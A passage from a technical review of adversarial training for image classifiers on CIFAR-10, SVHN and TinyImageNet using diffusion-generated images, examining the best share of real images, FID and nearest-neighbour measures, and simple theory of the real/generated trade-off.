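| 10 million | 1.4 | 86 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 0.7 | 171 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 429 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting is severe with 50,000 generated images, mild with 200,000, and absent with 500,000 or more. The real images appear equally often in all the mixtures, so the overfitting comes from repeating a small set of generated images or from having too few distinct images overall, not from repeating the real images more.

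Robust accuracy rises by 1.77 points between 500,000 and 50 million generated images, far more than the measured spread. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that images beyond the first 500,000 bring no significant improvement, which is true only of overfitting, since it has already disappeared by then. The 0.70-point gain from one million to five million images combines the effect of a larger pool with the effect of no longer selecting images. The final 0.48 points, gained beyond five million, come from pools that are all unselected.

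They attribute the levelling-off to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10. The length of training could also explain it. In 400 epochs with a real-image share of 0.3, the network trains on 14 million generated images, counting repeats, so it uses less than a third of a 50-million pool. Increasing the pool from 20 million to 50 million therefore changes the training data very little.

Longer runs support this explanation. At a share of 0.2, with batches of 2,048 and 1,600 epochs, the same network reaches 66.34% with five million images, 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. Going from five million to 50 million adds 0.83 points, compared with 0.48 in the shorter runs at 0.3. Similarly, at a share of 0.3, going from the filtered million to the unfiltered five million adds 1.44 points with 800 epochs and batches of 1,024, twice as much as with 400 epochs and batches of 512. The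 benefit of a larger pool therefore depends on how long the network trains, and the best share may depend on it too. The three pairs at five million images are inconclusive on the best share, because with longer training the advantage of 0.2 shrinks in accuracy under AutoAttack but grows in clean accuracy.

Of these pools, only the million-image pool had a full sweep of the share of photographs, and the five-million pool had only a comparison of 0.2 with 0.3, so the table does not show how the best share changes with pool size. At a share of 0.3, the weight of each photograph relative to a generated image differs greatly across the table. With 50,000 generated images, which equals the number of photographs, each photograph counts for less than half as much as a generated image. Photographs are the more reliable source, so a higher share might well have done better. With 50 million generated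 images, each photograph counts for 429 times as much as a generated image, and a lower share might have done better. Tuning would raise some of these accuracies and leave others unchanged, so the true benefit of a larger pool could be smaller or larger than the table suggests.

### Varying image quality at a fixed share

The team also varied the quality of the generated images by changing the number of denoising steps. Fewer steps take less time but leave more errors in the images. The team again used a million images and a default share of 0.3, and tested EDM both with and without class labels as input.

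| Denoising steps | FID, class given | AutoAttack accuracy, class given | FID, no class given | AutoAttack accuracy, no class given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Going from 5 steps to 20 adds 5.57 points when EDM is given the class. Most of the gain comes between 5 steps and 10, where FID falls from 35.54 to 2.48. From 15 steps upwards, the differences are close to the run-to-run spread. (The 5-step figures may contain a small error. They are slightly higher than the corresponding PGD-40 figures, 57.33% and 56.92%, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The two columns may have been swapped in those rows.)

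Even the 5-step images, with an untuned share, beat photographs alone by about 3 points. In the 2021 sweep, VDVAE images gained only 1.07 points at their best share, despite a better FID of 26.44. The comparison is loose because the two experiments use different training recipes, but it suggests that FID is a poor measure for comparing the value of images from different kinds of generator.

In the EDM experiments too, a better FID does not always produce a more accurate network. Class-conditional EDM with 10 sampling steps has a worse FID than unconditional EDM with 20 steps (2.48 against 1.96), but the network trained on its images is more accurate both under attack (62.81% against 62.45%) and without one (90.96% against 89.76%). Label errors could explain the difference, because an ordinary classifier labels the unconditional images. However, these errors should be rare, since the classifier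 has a test accuracy of 96.15% and the team kept only the images it was most confident about. The experiment does not establish the cause.

In a further test, Wang and colleagues generated images from one published diffusion model by three methods, in nearly equal time, and trained classifiers on a million images from each. As the FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 to 2.98, robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% to 61.46%. All three sets came from the same trained weights, so the gain of almost one point came from a better way of generating images rather than further training on the photographs.

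The million-image sweep used the default class-conditional, 20-step images, and the team did not retune the share of real images for the other sets. At a share of 0.3, generated images fill 70% of every batch, which is probably too much for the 5-step images, whose FID is 35.54. The Gaussian images of 2021 worked best at 20% of the batch and did harm above 50%. Some of the 5.57-point gap between 5 and 20 steps may therefore come from using the wrong share for the 5-step images.

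Finding out how the best share changes from pool to pool would require a sweep for each pool. Testing five shares on each of four pools gives 20 settings, and each setting would need about five runs to detect a gap of 0.2 points reliably. The WRN-28-10 takes 3.45 minutes per epoch on four A100 GPUs, or 23 hours for 400 epochs, so all 100 runs would take about three months on those GPUs.

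## Tuned ratios compared across generators and datasets

On CIFAR-10, a million DDPM images and a million EDM images both worked best at a real share of about 0.3, while the far cruder Gaussian images needed 0.8. This suggests that a better generator lowers the best real share, though CIFAR-10 alone provides few cases to test this. The 2021 team also tested a range of shares on CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet with DDPM images, and the 2023 team chose shares for the same three datasets with EDM images.

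### Three more sweeps with DDPM images

Each sweep used a WRN-28-10, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a million generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues published the CIFAR-100 and SVHN sweeps. Gowal and colleagues reported them again with the same gains and added a sweep on TinyImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under AA+MT, except for TinyImageNet, where it gives the lower of the accuracies under AA+MT and AutoAttack.

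| Dataset | Real images alone | Best mixture | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 28.75% | 31.23% | +2.48 | +0.13 |
| SVHN | 56.83% | 60.90% | +4.07 | +1.28 |
| TinyImageNet | 21.56% | 26.66% | +5.10 | +9.39 |

CIFAR-100 gained least from the DDPM images. The same network trained with CutMix and no generated images reached 30.50% robust and 62.97% clean accuracy, so using the DDPM images instead gave only 0.7 points more robust accuracy and 3.8 points less clean accuracy. On SVHN, by contrast, CutMix added only 0.5 points of robust accuracy.

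Wrong labels probably account for part of the weak result on CIFAR-100. The classifier that labelled the DDPM images mislabels one in five real CIFAR-100 test images, compared with about one in 29 on SVHN. TRADES uses the label only in the loss on unaltered images, so label errors should hurt clean accuracy most, and clean accuracy hardly changed with the DDPM images. When Wang and colleagues switched to the class-conditional EDM, it rose to 68.06%, almost 9 points above the DDPM mixture. The same switch on CIFAR-10 gained about 5 points. The EDM images are also of higher quality, so better labels can't explain the whole gain.

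The TinyImageNet gain is the largest of the three, but it is not comparable with the others. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, 500 for each of its 200 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels. The DDPM had trained on the whole of ImageNet, which has up to 1,300 photographs per class, and so its images could carry information from photographs that the classifier never received. (One footnote in the paper names StyleGAN2 as the generator for this dataset. The main text and another footnote both give the ImageNet DDPM, so the odd footnote is probably a leftover.)

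Wang and colleagues also trained an EDM on TinyImageNet alone, which is a fairer test. Its images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With images from a published EDM trained on ImageNet, the same classifier reached 31.30%. Most of the benefit on this dataset therefore seems to come from the extra photographs used to train the ImageNet model.

### Where the best shares are on record

Both 2021 papers plot these sweeps but never state the best share in the text. A comparison table that Wang and colleagues published two years later gives values for two of the datasets, 0.4 for SVHN and 0.3 for TinyImageNet. They presumably read the peaks off the graphs or asked the earlier team.

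No source gives a value for CIFAR-100. The 2021 share was probably 0.3, the preprint's default, since the preprint states no exception for CIFAR-100. This is weak evidence, because the preprint states no exception for SVHN either, yet the later table lists 0.4 for that dataset.

The next table collects the known shares. FID refers to the generator's output before any selection, as far as the papers make clear.

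| Dataset | Real images | Generator | FID | Generated images | Real share | Basis for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 1 million | 0.8 | Sweep |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | DDPM | 3.15 | 1 million | 0.3 | Sweep |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | EDM | 1.82 | 1 million | 0.3 | Sweep |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | EDM | 1.82 | 5 million or more | 0.2 | Comparison with 0.3 only, at 5 million |
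| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | DDPM | 5.58 | 1 million | Probably 0.3 | Sweep, best value unstated |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | EDM | 2.09 | 1 million | 0.3 | No published sweep |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | EDM | 2.09 | 50 million | 0.2 | No published sweep |
| SVHN | 73,257 | DDPM | 4.89 | 1 million | 0.4 | Sweep, value from the later table |
| SVHN | 73,257 | EDM | 1.39 | 1 million and 50 million | 0.2 | No published sweep |
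| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | Not reported | 1 million | 0.4 | No published sweep |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | DDPM trained on ImageNet | Not reported | 1 million | 0.3 | Sweep, value from the later table |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | EDM trained on ImageNet | Not reported | 1 million | 0.2 | No published sweep |

For ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a share of 0.8 with five million DDPM images. However, ImageNet has about 1.3 million real photographs, and they report no sweep over the share.

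### Does a better generator lower the best real share?

Seven rows have a million generated images and a known FID. From best FID to worst, their real shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Only the CIFAR-100 DDPM row is out of order, which looks like good support for the claim.

However, this pattern depends on very few rows. Without the Gaussian images, the shares range only from 0.2 to 0.4, and the 0.2 and 0.4 both come from SVHN. The other four rows all have a share of 0.3, although their FIDs range from 1.82 to 5.58.

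FID is also hard to compare across datasets. The Inception network may respond differently to cropped digits than to photographs of objects. With five denoising steps, EDM has an FID of 24.5 on CIFAR-100, 35.5 on CIFAR-10 and 125.8 on SVHN, but with 20 to 25 steps, SVHN has the lowest FID of the three. So an FID of 4.89 on SVHN may not mean worse images than an FID of 3.15 on CIFAR-10.

SVHN might have needed a higher share of real images than CIFAR-10 in 2021 for reasons unrelated to FID. It has nearly 50% more real images, so at a share of 0.4 each one carries 9.1 times the weight of a generated image, close to the 8.6 for CIFAR-10 at 0.3. The generated pool also has equal numbers of each digit, while the real training set has about three times as many 1s as 9s. If the test set is similarly uneven, real images help to match its proportions.

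Comparisons within a dataset avoid these problems, and the best ones use CIFAR-10. One team swept Gaussian and DDPM images in the same way and found that the best share of real images fell from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop too large to be noise. Very poor generated images need many more real ones alongside them. The best share on CIFAR-10 was the same for DDPM and EDM images, although robust accuracy was 3.2 points higher with EDM, using batches of 1,024 and 800 epochs. This is the only case in which two good generators both have a published sweep with a known peak, and the two sweeps could have missed a small shift.

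The StyleGAN2, BigGAN and VDVAE sweeps on CIFAR-10 would add data points between FIDs of 2.57 and 26.44, but Gowal and colleagues show the best shares for these three generators only in a graph.

Among good generators, SVHN provides the strongest support for the claim. When EDM replaced DDPM, FID fell from 4.89 to 1.39 and the share fell from 0.4 to 0.2. CIFAR-10 could be considered a weak test of the claim, because FID improved by a factor of only 1.7 there, compared with 3.5 on SVHN.

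The accuracies do not fit that defence well. With a million images, the switch to EDM raised robust accuracy on SVHN by 0.95 points, from 60.90% to 61.85%, less than a third of the gain on CIFAR-10. If generators are judged by how much their images help the classifier, the generator improved least on SVHN, where the real share fell most. A share of 0.2 may have been a poor choice for SVHN, and EDM may have gained more at another share, but then the SVHN row is not evidence about the best share.

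The CIFAR-100 results add almost nothing to this comparison. The share apparently stayed at 0.3 even though FID fell from 5.58 to 2.09 and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 30.81% to 35.65%. But the share used with EDM follows the rule for CIFAR-10, so it may have stayed constant only because nobody looked for a better one.

On TinyImageNet, the share of real images falls from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2 as robust accuracy rises from 23.40% to 26.66% to 31.30%. This fits the claim if accuracy stands in for the missing FIDs, but that is partly circular because the share itself affects accuracy. The generator with the 0.4 share is an EDM, the newer design, but it trained on 100,000 images, while the other two trained on more than a million. The step from 0.4 to 0.3 therefore probably reflects the generator's training data. Images from an ImageNet model, like outside photographs, add information that the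 original training set lacks, so giving them more of the batch makes sense even if they look no more realistic. The step from 0.3 to 0.2 is better evidence for the claim because both generators trained on ImageNet, but it compares one team's sweep with another team's unexplained setting.

### Other differences between the rows

A sweep varies only the share, and it shows how much accuracy drops when the share is wrong. A single chosen setting does neither, so the table above would look the same whether 0.2 beat 0.4 on SVHN by a tenth of a point or by two points.

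Whether the generated images were filtered also varies with the generator. Wang and colleagues used a share of 0.3 with their filtered million-image CIFAR pools, and 0.2 with the unfiltered SVHN pools and the larger, unfiltered CIFAR pools. Among their settings, filtering therefore predicts the share about as well as generator quality does, except for the EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, where they used a share of 0.4 with an unfiltered pool.

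On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the switch to EDM also replaced pseudo-labels with the classes requested from the generator. More reliable labels are a reason to use more generated images, regardless of image quality. This effect is probably small on SVHN, where pseudo-labels reduced robust accuracy only slightly in Carmon and colleagues' experiments. It could be large on CIFAR-100, but the share of generated images did not change there.

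The published epoch counts are not directly comparable, because a 2021 epoch is 50,000 images on every dataset, while a 2023 epoch is the size of the original training set. The later table lists 800 epochs and batches of 1,024 for both generators on SVHN. If 2023 epochs were also the size of the training set there, the EDM network trained on about 59 million images and the DDPM network on 40 million, or 20 million if the 400 epochs that Gowal and colleagues give are right. On TinyImageNet, both networks trained on 40 million images, although the EDM network had 400 epochs and the DDPM network 800. The two teams also used different code and different attack settings during training.

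Some of the shares were probably carried over from other settings. The 0.3 on CIFAR-100 could come straight from CIFAR-10, and the 0.2 for 50 million SVHN images could come from the million-image setting or from the CIFAR rule for large pools. Departures from the defaults are stronger evidence of tuning. For a million SVHN images, Wang and colleagues used neither 0.3, their own rule for a million images, nor 0.4, the earlier value for SVHN. They also chose different shares for two EDMs on TinyImageNet. They very likely tried several values on both datasets, but without the results there is no way to tell how many they tried or how close the alternatives came.

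## What measurements of the generated images show

FID compares two sets of images as wholes, so a generator that only copied its training set would score almost perfectly. Gowal and colleagues therefore added two measurements based on nearest neighbours: complementarity, which is how much the generated images add to the training set instead of repeating it, and coverage, which is how much of the real distribution they reach.

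### The nearest-neighbour test

The test uses 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the 10,000 test images and 10,000 images from the generated pool. It has four steps:

1. Pass every image through the pretrained Inception network and keep the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer computes.
2. Reduce these to 100 numbers with a principal component analysis fitted to the real images.
3. For each generated image, find the closest of the other 29,999 images.
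4. Record whether that neighbour is a training image, a test image or another generated image ("self" in the table below).

With a perfect generator, the three sets would be samples from one distribution, and each would supply a third of the neighbours. To measure coverage, the team finds the closest training image and closest test image to each generated image, then counts the distinct real images found. Even a perfect generator would score well below 100%, because several generated images often share a neighbour. The training images cover 52.27% of the test set, so about 52% is the practical maximum.

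| Source | Train | Test | Self | Coverage of training images | Coverage of test images | FID | Robust accuracy at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian per class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.36% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 34.20% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 38.86% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 50.16% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
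| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.07% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM comes closest to the even split, and its images cover 94% as much of the test set as real training images do. Its self share is still 8 points above a third, and the sampling error is only about half a point, so DDPM images differ measurably from photographs. At the other extreme, 10,000 Gaussian images have only 1,224 distinct test images as neighbours.

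A high self share can arise because the generated images lie far from real ones, because they are too similar to each other, or because the pool was filtered. The team filtered the BigGAN and VDVAE pools but says it did not filter the DDPM pool. Rebuffi and colleagues ran the test on a DDPM pool that they describe as filtered, using features from another network, LPIPS, built to match human judgements of similarity. The self share was 58.05%, compared with 42.41% for the later DDPM pool in the same feature space. Filtering could therefore explain much of the gap between BigGAN and DDPM in the table.

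The choice of feature space also affects whether DDPM appears to favour its training images. With Inception features, DDPM images are equally close to training and test images. With LPIPS features, 31.20% have a training image as their nearest neighbour and 26.39% a test image. Gowal and colleagues consider the two sets of results similar, and the generators do rank in the same order in both.

The test also detects copying poorly. It compares generated images with only 10,000 of the generator's 50,000 training images, so the original of a copied image would be among them one time in five. A generator that copied every image would therefore have a train share only about 20 points above its test share, whereas Gowal and colleagues write that all its neighbours would be in the training set. For StyleGAN2 the difference is 0.91 points, with a standard error of about 0.74, which gives little support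 to their suggestion of slight memorisation. Coverage supports it somewhat better. StyleGAN2 images cover 1.87 points more of the training images than of the test images, while for DDPM the two figures are almost equal.

### FID and robust accuracy

FID alone does not predict how useful a generator will be, as the StyleGAN2 and DDPM rows show. The self share and the coverage of test images both rank all five sources in order of robust accuracy. But FID misorders only StyleGAN2 and DDPM, so the evidence that the other two measures are better comes from a single pair of generators.

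Rebuffi and colleagues also measured the half-million real photographs from another collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. The photographs had an FID of 2.80, between those of StyleGAN2 and DDPM images, although they gave higher robust accuracy than either. Their neighbours in LPIPS space split 30.12% train, 29.20% test and 40.68% self, missing the ideal of one third each by nearly as much as DDPM images do.

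CutMix, the cut-and-paste augmentation, does not fit the complementarity results. Only 7.40% of CutMix images have a test image as their nearest neighbour, half the figure for BigGAN, yet CutMix alone gave higher robust accuracy than the best BigGAN mixture. Coverage of the test set is higher for CutMix (45.63%) than for BigGAN (39.06%), which matches their order in robust accuracy. But coverage is just as high for mixup, which blends two photographs and improved robust accuracy much less.

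Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found larger failures of FID in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They generated a million images from each of seven CIFAR-10 generators, trained a ResNet-18 on each set with no real images, and tested each classifier on real images under attack. They also proposed a measure called ARC. To compute it, they train a classifier to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbs both, and repeat this with larger and larger perturbations. ARC is the area between the classifier's accuracy and the 50% it would get by guessing. A small ARC means that slight perturbations make the two kinds of image indistinguishable.

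| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy, generated images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

The generator with the worst FID beats DiffBigGAN by 11 points. ARC ranks all seven generators correctly, though the last three are so close that their order may be due to chance. The same network trained on the 50,000 real images reached 48.7%, so this experiment independently confirms that a million DDPM images can train a more robust classifier than the real ones.

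ARC also helps indicate which differences matter. Without perturbations, even a four-layer network can tell real images from those of every generator, including DDPM, with nearly 100% accuracy. Once an attacker can alter the images slightly, almost no detectable difference remains between DDPM images and photographs. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore patterns that small perturbations can erase, which may be why such easily detected traces of the generator do so little harm.

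None of these measures gives the share of real images to use in a batch. The best share is known only for the Gaussian images and DDPM, and two points cannot establish how it varies with the self share or coverage. Even if it were known for all five sets of images, five points would be few.

### Training on generated images alone

Gowal and colleagues also used a classifier to measure how far generated images fall short of real ones. They trained a WRN-28-10 on up to a million DDPM or BigGAN images and no real ones (a real share of 0), then tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set and on 10,000 fresh images from the same generator. The last column of the table is the difference between the two robust accuracies. The figures for fresh images are calculated from the other two columns.

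| Training images | Fresh generated images | Real test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million DDPM | 64.17% | 58.43% | 5.74 points |
| 1 million BigGAN | 94.95% | 43.34% | 51.61 points |

The network was not trained on either test set, so memorising individual training images cannot explain the gap. The gap comes from differences between the generated images and the photographs. The BigGAN classifier's 95% accuracy on fresh BigGAN samples shows that it learned BigGAN's distribution very well, although the team describes it as overfitting to BigGAN samples. That distribution is much easier to classify than the real one, possibly because, as the team suggests, the images vary so little. Filtering may also have made the fresh BigGAN images easier, since the hard ones would already have been removed if the images passed through the same classifier filter as the pool.

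Real images in the batch can supply some of what is missing by making the network train on cases that the generator rarely or never produces. The results fit this explanation, since adding photographs helped far more with BigGAN, which has the larger gap, than with DDPM. But the size of the gap does not equal the number of points that photographs could recover, because real images may be harder than generated ones for any classifier, and the same 50,000 photographs are available in both cases. The gap also does not show which images are missing.

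Being easy to classify does not make a generated image useless. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) argue that the most useful generated images are easier to separate by class than real ones. They altered the sampling of diffusion models to push images apart in a network's feature space and trained a WRN-28-10 with the results on CIFAR-10. Across two samplers and three pool sizes, robust accuracy changed by between −0.12 and +0.71 points, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.28 over three runs, so any benefit is small. BigGAN images are very easy to classify but make poor training data, so separability alone does not make images useful.

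### Copies and rare cases

A generated image that copies a training image adds nothing to the batch. Recent searches suggest that diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 produce few copies. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) compares 10,000 images from each of several models, including EDM, with their two nearest training images in pixel space. It counts an image as memorised if the nearest is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. No generated CIFAR-10 image meets this criterion, although 19 of the 10,000 real test images do.

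The ratio of distances does not flag a copy of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both instances. Repeated images are also the ones that a model is most likely to copy. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with planted duplicates memorised duplicated images, but the paper's measure of memorisation could barely tell training images that appeared once from test images (an AUC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance).

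*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) searches for copies by comparing both pixels and features, and finds more of them, with 426 to 530 matching pairs among 100,000 images from each of four models. The paper recommends removing repeated images before training the generator. The copies are still only about half a percent of the images, too few to waste much of a batch or to explain the 5-point lean of DDPM images towards the training set in LPIPS space.

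Rare kinds of image are harder to measure. The nearest-neighbour test uses 10,000 generated images, so a kind that makes up one in 10,000 would appear about once, and the totals would not reveal whether it was missing. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that copying depends on how thinly the training images are spread around a given image, and that this dependence weakens as the training set grows. A generator is therefore most likely to lack the material to produce something new when it generates unusual images.

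Studies of non-adversarial training suggest that generators miss difficult cases. In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 reproduces some classes more faithfully than others, which affects a classifier's accuracy on each class. Hashimoto and Eaton (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, find that generated images are often simplified, typical examples that are easier to classify than real ones. Their datasets are small and unlike common image datasets, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10, but it resembles what the BigGAN gap shows.

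Restoring rare cases may not be the reason photographs help a robust classifier. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorising them, and that removing them from training on subsets of CIFAR-10 improves robustness. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes similar earlier work, in which memorising unusual but correctly labelled images raised clean accuracy and did little for robust accuracy, while memorising mislabelled ones reduced robustness. Some of the cases a generator leaves out may therefore not be needed for robust accuracy. The 2.3 points that photographs add to DDPM images might come more from correct labels, or from accurate versions of ordinary images that the generator draws slightly wrong, than from the rarest cases in the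 training set.

A classifier trained only on generated images may also fall short partly because a finite pool of images does not capture everything the diffusion model learned from the photographs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal alongside its images. This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the representations and images complemented each other.

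## Theory of why real images still help

If a generator matched the real distribution exactly, the original photographs would have no special role in training. Gowal and colleagues ask how far a generator can fall short of this ideal before its images produce a worse network. Their reference is a network that minimises adversarial error over the true distribution of images, all correctly labelled. They compare it with a network of the same design that minimises adversarial error over the generator's distribution, with pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier.

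### Four conditions on the generated images

They call an image realistic if the true distribution can produce it. They assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the perturbation limit of each other, and then state four conditions:

1. The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
2. The generator produces every set of realistic images with the same probability as the true distribution.
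3. The generator never produces an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier, meaning an image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different label.
4. The generator has some chance, however small, of producing an image in every region of the realistic set.

Under Proposition 1, if Conditions 1 and 2 hold, training a network of limited capacity on generated images gives as good a network as training it on the true distribution. This follows because the two training objectives are the same when the labels are correct and the distributions are identical. For a generator that is close but imperfect, the paper cites earlier results that bound adversarial error by the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. A closer generator should therefore give a more robust network.

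For networks of unlimited capacity, Proposition 2 replaces Condition 2 with the much weaker Conditions 3 and 4. Condition 3 rules out conflicting labels around any realistic image, so such a network can reach zero adversarial error on the generator's images. Because the labels are correct and the generator reaches every region, a network that does this must also have zero error on the true distribution. How often each kind of image appears no longer matters, because the network never has to give up accuracy on one kind to gain it on another.

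Condition 3 is easy to meet in practice, because random sampling very rarely hits an adversarial example. Gowal and his co-authors use Conditions 1, 3 and 4 to explain why even blurry Gaussian images improved robustness. But those images do not strictly meet Condition 4. Each class's images vary in only 200 of 3,072 directions, and almost every photograph contains fine detail that the Gaussian cannot produce. Both propositions also concern whole distributions, whereas a network of unlimited capacity could memorise a finite pool of images. The team became more cautious about the argument, changing its heading from "Randomness is Enough" in the preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues to "Randomness might be enough" in the conference paper.

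### What a higher real share changes

The propositions describe training on generated images alone. Gowal and colleagues account for real images by treating the mixture as the output of one improved generator. With probability α, it returns a training photograph with its true label, and otherwise it returns a generated image with a pseudo-label. Raising α makes the labels more accurate and the images more realistic, which brings the mixture closer to Conditions 1 and 2. But it also leaves fewer new images in each batch, because more of them repeat the training set.

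This argument describes the trade-off but doesn't determine the best share of real images. None of the four conditions accounts for the benefit of new images. If a higher α always brought the mixture closer to the true distribution, the best choice under the propositions would be to use only real images. The argument leaves out that 50,000 real images have the right content but are too few to represent the true distribution perfectly. Generated images are slightly wrong but plentiful.

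### Experiments on the conditions

To test Condition 1, the team trained networks with a million DDPM images and varied the accuracy of the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels. With the standard classifier, which was 95.68% accurate, the WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy and the WRN-70-16 reached 63.58%. With a 74.47% accurate classifier, they reached 58.15% and 59.83%. If the runs were otherwise alike, the 21-point drop in classifier accuracy lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by 2.6 points. At that rate, correcting every remaining wrong label would add about half a point. Photographs at α = 0.3 replace only 30% of the pseudo-labels, so better labels probably explain little of the 2.3-point gain from adding photographs to DDPM images.

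The conditions on the distribution are harder to test because nobody can sample from the true distribution of photographs, so the team used BigGAN's distribution instead. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN and Gaussian images and tested them on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, the training distribution approached the test distribution, and adversarial error fell close to zero for networks of every size.

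In another set of runs, 99% of the training images were Gaussian and 1%, about ten images in a batch of 1,024, came from BigGAN. The BigGAN images covered anywhere from none to all ten of the classes. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes covered, and rose more for larger networks. With all ten classes covered, the WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than the much smaller ResNet-18. A very small number of realistic images can therefore help a great deal if the network has enough capacity to fit them along with the rest of the data.

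However, BigGAN images are much easier to classify than photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The BigGAN images in these runs also came from the test distribution's own generator, which can supply any number of them, rather than from a fixed set of 50,000 that the generator of the other images had already trained on. The runs are therefore better evidence about realistic images in general than about repeated photographs.

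If the capacity argument is right, larger networks should do well with a lower real share, but the published sweeps all use the WRN-28-10. Results at fixed shares fit the argument loosely. With 100 million DDPM images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 7.9 points for the ResNet-18 and by 8.9 and 9.0 for the two wide networks, so capacity made little difference with a good generator. On ImageNet, five million DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 42.57% to 42.75% for a ResNet-50 and from 44.44% to 45.30% for the larger ResNet-152. Gowal and his co-authors cite this as support for the argument, though both gains are small. The ResNet-152 gained 2.27 points with half as much training, so part of the difference between networks may come from how far each had trained.

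### A simple model of the trade-off

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to estimate the mean of a distribution with variance σ². There are n real draws, and M generated draws whose own mean is off by a bias b. The estimate gives weight α to the average of the real draws and 1 − α to the average of the generated ones. (Their paper uses α for the weight on the generated draws.) If all the draws are independent and have the same variance, the expected squared error is

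$$\alpha^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \;+\; (1-\alpha)^2\left(b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right).$$

Write A for σ²/n, the error of the real average, and B for b² + σ²/M, the error of the generated average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{B}{A+B}.$$

Adding generated samples shrinks σ²/M but does not change the bias. As M grows, α* therefore falls toward b²/(A + b²) rather than zero. With no bias, α* would equal n/(n + M), which weights every sample equally. In this model, bias is the only reason to give a real sample more weight than a generated one.

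The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers. Take σ² = 1 and n = 50,000, and suppose α* is 0.3 with a million generated draws, as on CIFAR-10. Then b² must be about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Five million draws of the same quality lower α* only to 0.28, and unlimited draws to 0.27. Halving b² with a million draws lowers it to 0.19. Improving quality therefore changes α* more than adding draws does, because bias already makes up most of the generated average's error at a million draws.

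b² would have to be more than a third smaller for α* to reach 0.2 with five million draws. If 0.2 really was better than 0.3 for the five-million-image EDM pool, the model suggests that the cause was the pool's content, such as its lack of filtering, rather than its size.

In the model, the best weight of one real draw relative to one generated draw is 1 + Mb²/σ². This is 8.6 for a million generated draws, 39 for five million and 380 for fifty million. The weight per photograph therefore rises steeply while the real share stays nearly constant, much as in the published recipes.

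Away from the best weight, the error grows as (A + B)(α − α*)², so it changes very little near the minimum. For DDPM, robust accuracy was 58.43% with generated images alone, 54.44% with real images alone and 60.73% at the best mixture. If robust accuracy also follows a parabola in α, these three values put its peak at α = 0.38, not far from the 0.3 in use. Moving 0.1 away from the peak would lower accuracy by only about 0.16 points, less than the sweeps could reliably detect.

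### When the generator has learned from the same images

Jain and colleagues assume that the generated data are independent of the real data. This is not true in the image recipes, because the diffusion model and the classifier are trained on the same photographs, and any peculiarity of those photographs may reappear in the generated images.

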